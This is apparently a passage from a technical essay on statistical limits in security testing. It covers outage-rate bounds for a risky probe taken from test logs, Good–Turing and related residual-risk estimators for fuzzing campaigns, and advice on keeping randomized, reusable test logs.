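| Harmless runs of the probe | Upper limit on its outage rate | Logged tests needed if 1% use the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100 |
| 10 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 300,000 |

An analyst who overlooked the difference between the two policies would count 1,000 harmless tests and report an upper limit of 0.3% on the outage rate. The correct limit is 26%, or about 260 outages in the next 1,000 tests.

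A policy that used the probe in only 20% of tests would have a smaller upper limit on its outage rate. Based on the other 990 tests, the outage rate of the ordinary probes is at most 0.3%, so the policy's rate is at most 0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 0.3%, or about 5.4%. Both limits have to hold, so the confidence is 90%. Reweighting the same log with Hoeffding's inequality would give a 95% limit of 77%, because each use of the probe would have a weight of 20. Treating each action separately gives a much tighter limit here and needs no recorded probabilities, but it assumes that the ten logged runs are typical of the runs the new policy would make. That assumption fails if testers avoided using the probe on fragile machines.

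The formula also requires the runs to be independent. Suppose 26% of device models always crash when probed and the rest never do. Ten runs on ten randomly chosen models would all be harmless only about 5% of the time, compared with 74% for ten runs on a single randomly chosen model, because the last nine runs would just repeat the first result. Similarly, 3,000 harmless runs spread over 30 models may provide only as much evidence as 30 independent runs, which raises the limit from 0.1% to 9.5%.

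Missed outages weaken the result further. If the monitoring detects only a quarter of outages, the upper limit on the outage rate is four times as high. That makes it 0.4% after 3,000 runs and more than 100% after ten, so ten runs can't rule out any outage rate.

### How fuzzing statistics estimate what is still unseen

A fuzzer produces far more data than a penetration tester, often millions of inputs a day. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal caught in a forest, and the path the input takes through the program as the animal's species. Ecologists already have methods for estimating how many species they have not yet seen.

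The central tool is the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation belongs to a new species as

number of species seen exactly once / number of observations.

Suppose a fuzzer has run 20 inputs. Nine took path A, five took B, three took C, and one each took D, E and F. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 3/20, or 15%.

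To see why the estimator works, suppose each input takes a given path with probability p. The chance that n inputs all miss the path and the next one takes it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that exactly one of n inputs takes it is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second expression by n gives almost the first. Adding up over all paths gives the estimator, which is the number of paths taken exactly once divided by n. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks it on 2,000 simulated cipher keys. In that sample, 802 keys appeared exactly once, for an estimate of 40.1%. In 1,000 further draws, 41.2% were new.

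Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image library for a week without a crash. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reach a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate was 0.8 in a million. The time since the last discovery was a much worse guide to this chance, because it fell from 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second even though new paths had become rarer.

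An estimate is not yet a guarantee. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove that for independent draws the true chance exceeds the Good–Turing estimate by at most

(1 + √2) √(log(4/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. For δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.16 after 1,000 inputs. After 63.6 million it is still 0.00063, about 90 times Böhme's estimate. A bound that took account of how rare discoveries are could be tighter.

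If the inputs were independent, the rare-harm formula would give a much lower upper limit on the chance of a crash. With no crash in 63.6 million inputs, the chance that the next one crashes the program would be below 1 in 20 million, at 95% confidence. The Good–Turing estimate is about 150 times higher because it counts every new path as a possible crash. It is more useful for deciding whether the fuzzer still has much to explore, and for fuzzers whose inputs are not independent.

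Böhme also estimates the total number of paths by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice. By this estimate, AFL had found 78% of the paths after 12 hours and 98% after 24, and he suggests that a tester should probably stop then. The 24-hour figure implies a total of about 5,200 paths, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the estimate was too low.

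### Fuzzers that get better as they run

The estimates assume that the chance of reaching each path stays fixed. A greybox fuzzer changes these chances by design. Suppose a crash requires two independent conditions, each met by one random input in 10,000. One random input in 100 million meets both. But an input that meets the first condition reaches new code, so the fuzzer saves it and generates variants of it. If the variants still meet the first condition, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the crash.

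This rise in the chance of discovery is called *adaptive bias*. Böhme's early experiments suggested that it did little damage to the estimates, but *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for fuzzers without feedback substantially understate the *residual risk*. The paper defines this as the remaining chance of discovering an error after a campaign has found none, and uses the chance of reaching new code as an upper bound on it. An engineer who relies on these estimators may stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the permitted risk.

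Two kinds of correction have been proposed. The *reset* estimator counts only discoveries made since the fuzzer last added a seed, or since one of the last few additions. The *mean local* estimator keeps a separate record for each seed and averages the results according to how often the fuzzer picks each one. Suppose an old seed has produced 10,000 inputs with five paths seen once, and a recent seed has produced 100 inputs with ten such paths. Pooling them gives an estimate of 15/10,100, or 0.15%. If the fuzzer now picks the recent seed 10% of the time, the mean local estimate is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1%.

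*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) addresses a different error. Many fuzzers record the blocks of code an input reaches, and one input can reach hundreds of new blocks at once. In the paper's example, four blocks have been seen exactly once after 99 inputs. The hundredth input enters a long, unexplored branch and raises that number to 1,021, so the Good–Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one block seen only once. There are three, which gives an estimate of 0.03.

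They tested this on eight programs with the coverage feedback switched off. The new estimator's median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. On the database program SQLite, the true chance of discovery fell to 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The new estimator reached that value after 7.2 minutes and Good–Turing after almost six hours. However, the chance of reaching new code is a poor estimate of the chance of finding a bug, even when it is estimated well. On four programs with bugs, the new estimator's average error was still 38 to 348 times the true risk.

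With feedback switched on, none of the methods was reliable across all eight programs.

| Estimator | Typical error with feedback |
|---|---|
| Reset | About 2,600 times too low |
| Mean local | About 70 times too high |
| Mean local, counting inputs instead of blocks | About 33 times too high |

A tester who relied on the reset estimator would be falsely reassured, while one who relied on either of the other two would mostly waste time. Part of the reset estimator's error may come from its formula, which, as Lee and Böhme print it, counts only recent discoveries but divides by all inputs since the start. Five discoveries in the last 1,000 inputs of a million-input campaign would then give 0.0005% instead of 0.5%. The best of the three estimators was too high by a factor of about two on SQLite, but by a factor of more than 600 on two other programs.

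Another proposal is to wait until the number of blocks reached exactly once equals the number reached exactly twice, in the hope that feedback no longer matters much by then. If a program had 1,000 equally likely blocks and each input reached one, this would happen after about 2,000 inputs, with about 271 blocks reached once, 271 reached twice and 135 not reached at all. The number reached once would be a safe upper limit on the number not reached. But if the program also had 10,000 blocks that were each reached by only one input in a billion, the counts would look the same and the limit would be far too low.

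Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test the rule in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, and have published their methods before their results. They will compare fuzzers with and without feedback on artificial programs whose amount of reachable code they know. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) also proposes artificial programs, because there is no general way to work out how much of a real program's code is reachable.

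### What each number can certify

| Method | What it can bound or estimate | Policy it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy evaluation | Average harm or reward per test | A new policy, if the log has overlap |
| Rare-harm formula | Outage rate of one action | Any policy that uses the action under the same conditions |
| Good–Turing and its corrections | Chance that the next input reaches something new | The fuzzer that produced the data |
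| Estimates of total coverage | Share of reachable paths or code already found | The fuzzer that produced the data |

The last column matters most for a new way of testing. Böhme notes that all his statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate by mutating its seeds. If those inputs never include a valid password, the estimated chance of discovery can fall to almost zero while everything behind the login page remains untested. A new fuzzer that can log in would start with a much higher chance of discovery, which cannot be predicted from the old data.

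None of these methods shows that a program has no vulnerabilities. Suppose a program fails only when an input contains one particular 64-bit number. A fuzzer that guesses the number at random will almost certainly miss it in a billion tries. The estimated risk per random input will be tiny and correct, but an attacker who reads the number in the program's code can trigger the failure on the first try.

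Estimates of severity have a similar limit. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses the differences in resource use observed so far to estimate the largest one a longer run might reveal. Similar statistics might help a tester estimate the longest delay a probe could cause, but short delays would give the tester no basis for predicting a crash with a separate cause.

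### How to keep a usable log

A tester who considers two next steps equally reasonable can let software choose between them at random. This takes little effort and prevents the tester's unrecorded impressions from determining which machine gets which probe. The random choice must come after the scope filter, so that the software chooses only among permitted actions. Douglas and colleagues point out that a log may need to cover many actions because the company may not yet know which policy it will want to evaluate.

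The software should save its options and their probabilities each time it makes a choice. Fuzzers are well suited to this because they already use random numbers. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests correcting adaptive bias as ecologists do, with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each observation by the inverse of its chance of entering the sample. Importance weighting uses the same idea. Long attacks should randomize only a few steps, because the weights can multiply with each random choice. If the software chooses between two equally likely options at each of ten steps, an attack that matches a new policy's fixed plan gets a weight of 1,024. Randomizing only two of the steps reduces the weight to 4.

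The analyst should restore a saved copy of the system between runs. This removes locked accounts and leftover files, so each run starts under the same conditions. It also restores the vulnerabilities, so two policies can search for the same ones. The analyst should record which vulnerability each run found, to count distinct vulnerabilities rather than repeated finds. The comparison applies to the saved version of the software, and a later version may have different flaws.

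The log should include side effects such as outages, delays and changed data, measured independently of the target's replies and for long enough to catch late damage. It should also include runs that found nothing or that someone stopped early. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) similarly asks companies that report vulnerabilities found by AI to publish the number of runs and the cost of failed ones. The number of runs matters because finding twenty vulnerabilities in 100 runs is a very different result from finding twenty in 10,000.

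Such a log would make the aggressive probe much easier to assess. If software chose the probe in 30% of tests on restored copies, 10,000 tests would include about 3,000 runs of it, enough to put its outage rate below 0.1% if none caused an outage. At the original 1%, getting 3,000 runs would take 300,000 tests. The copies would have to include the fragile machines that human testers had learned to avoid.
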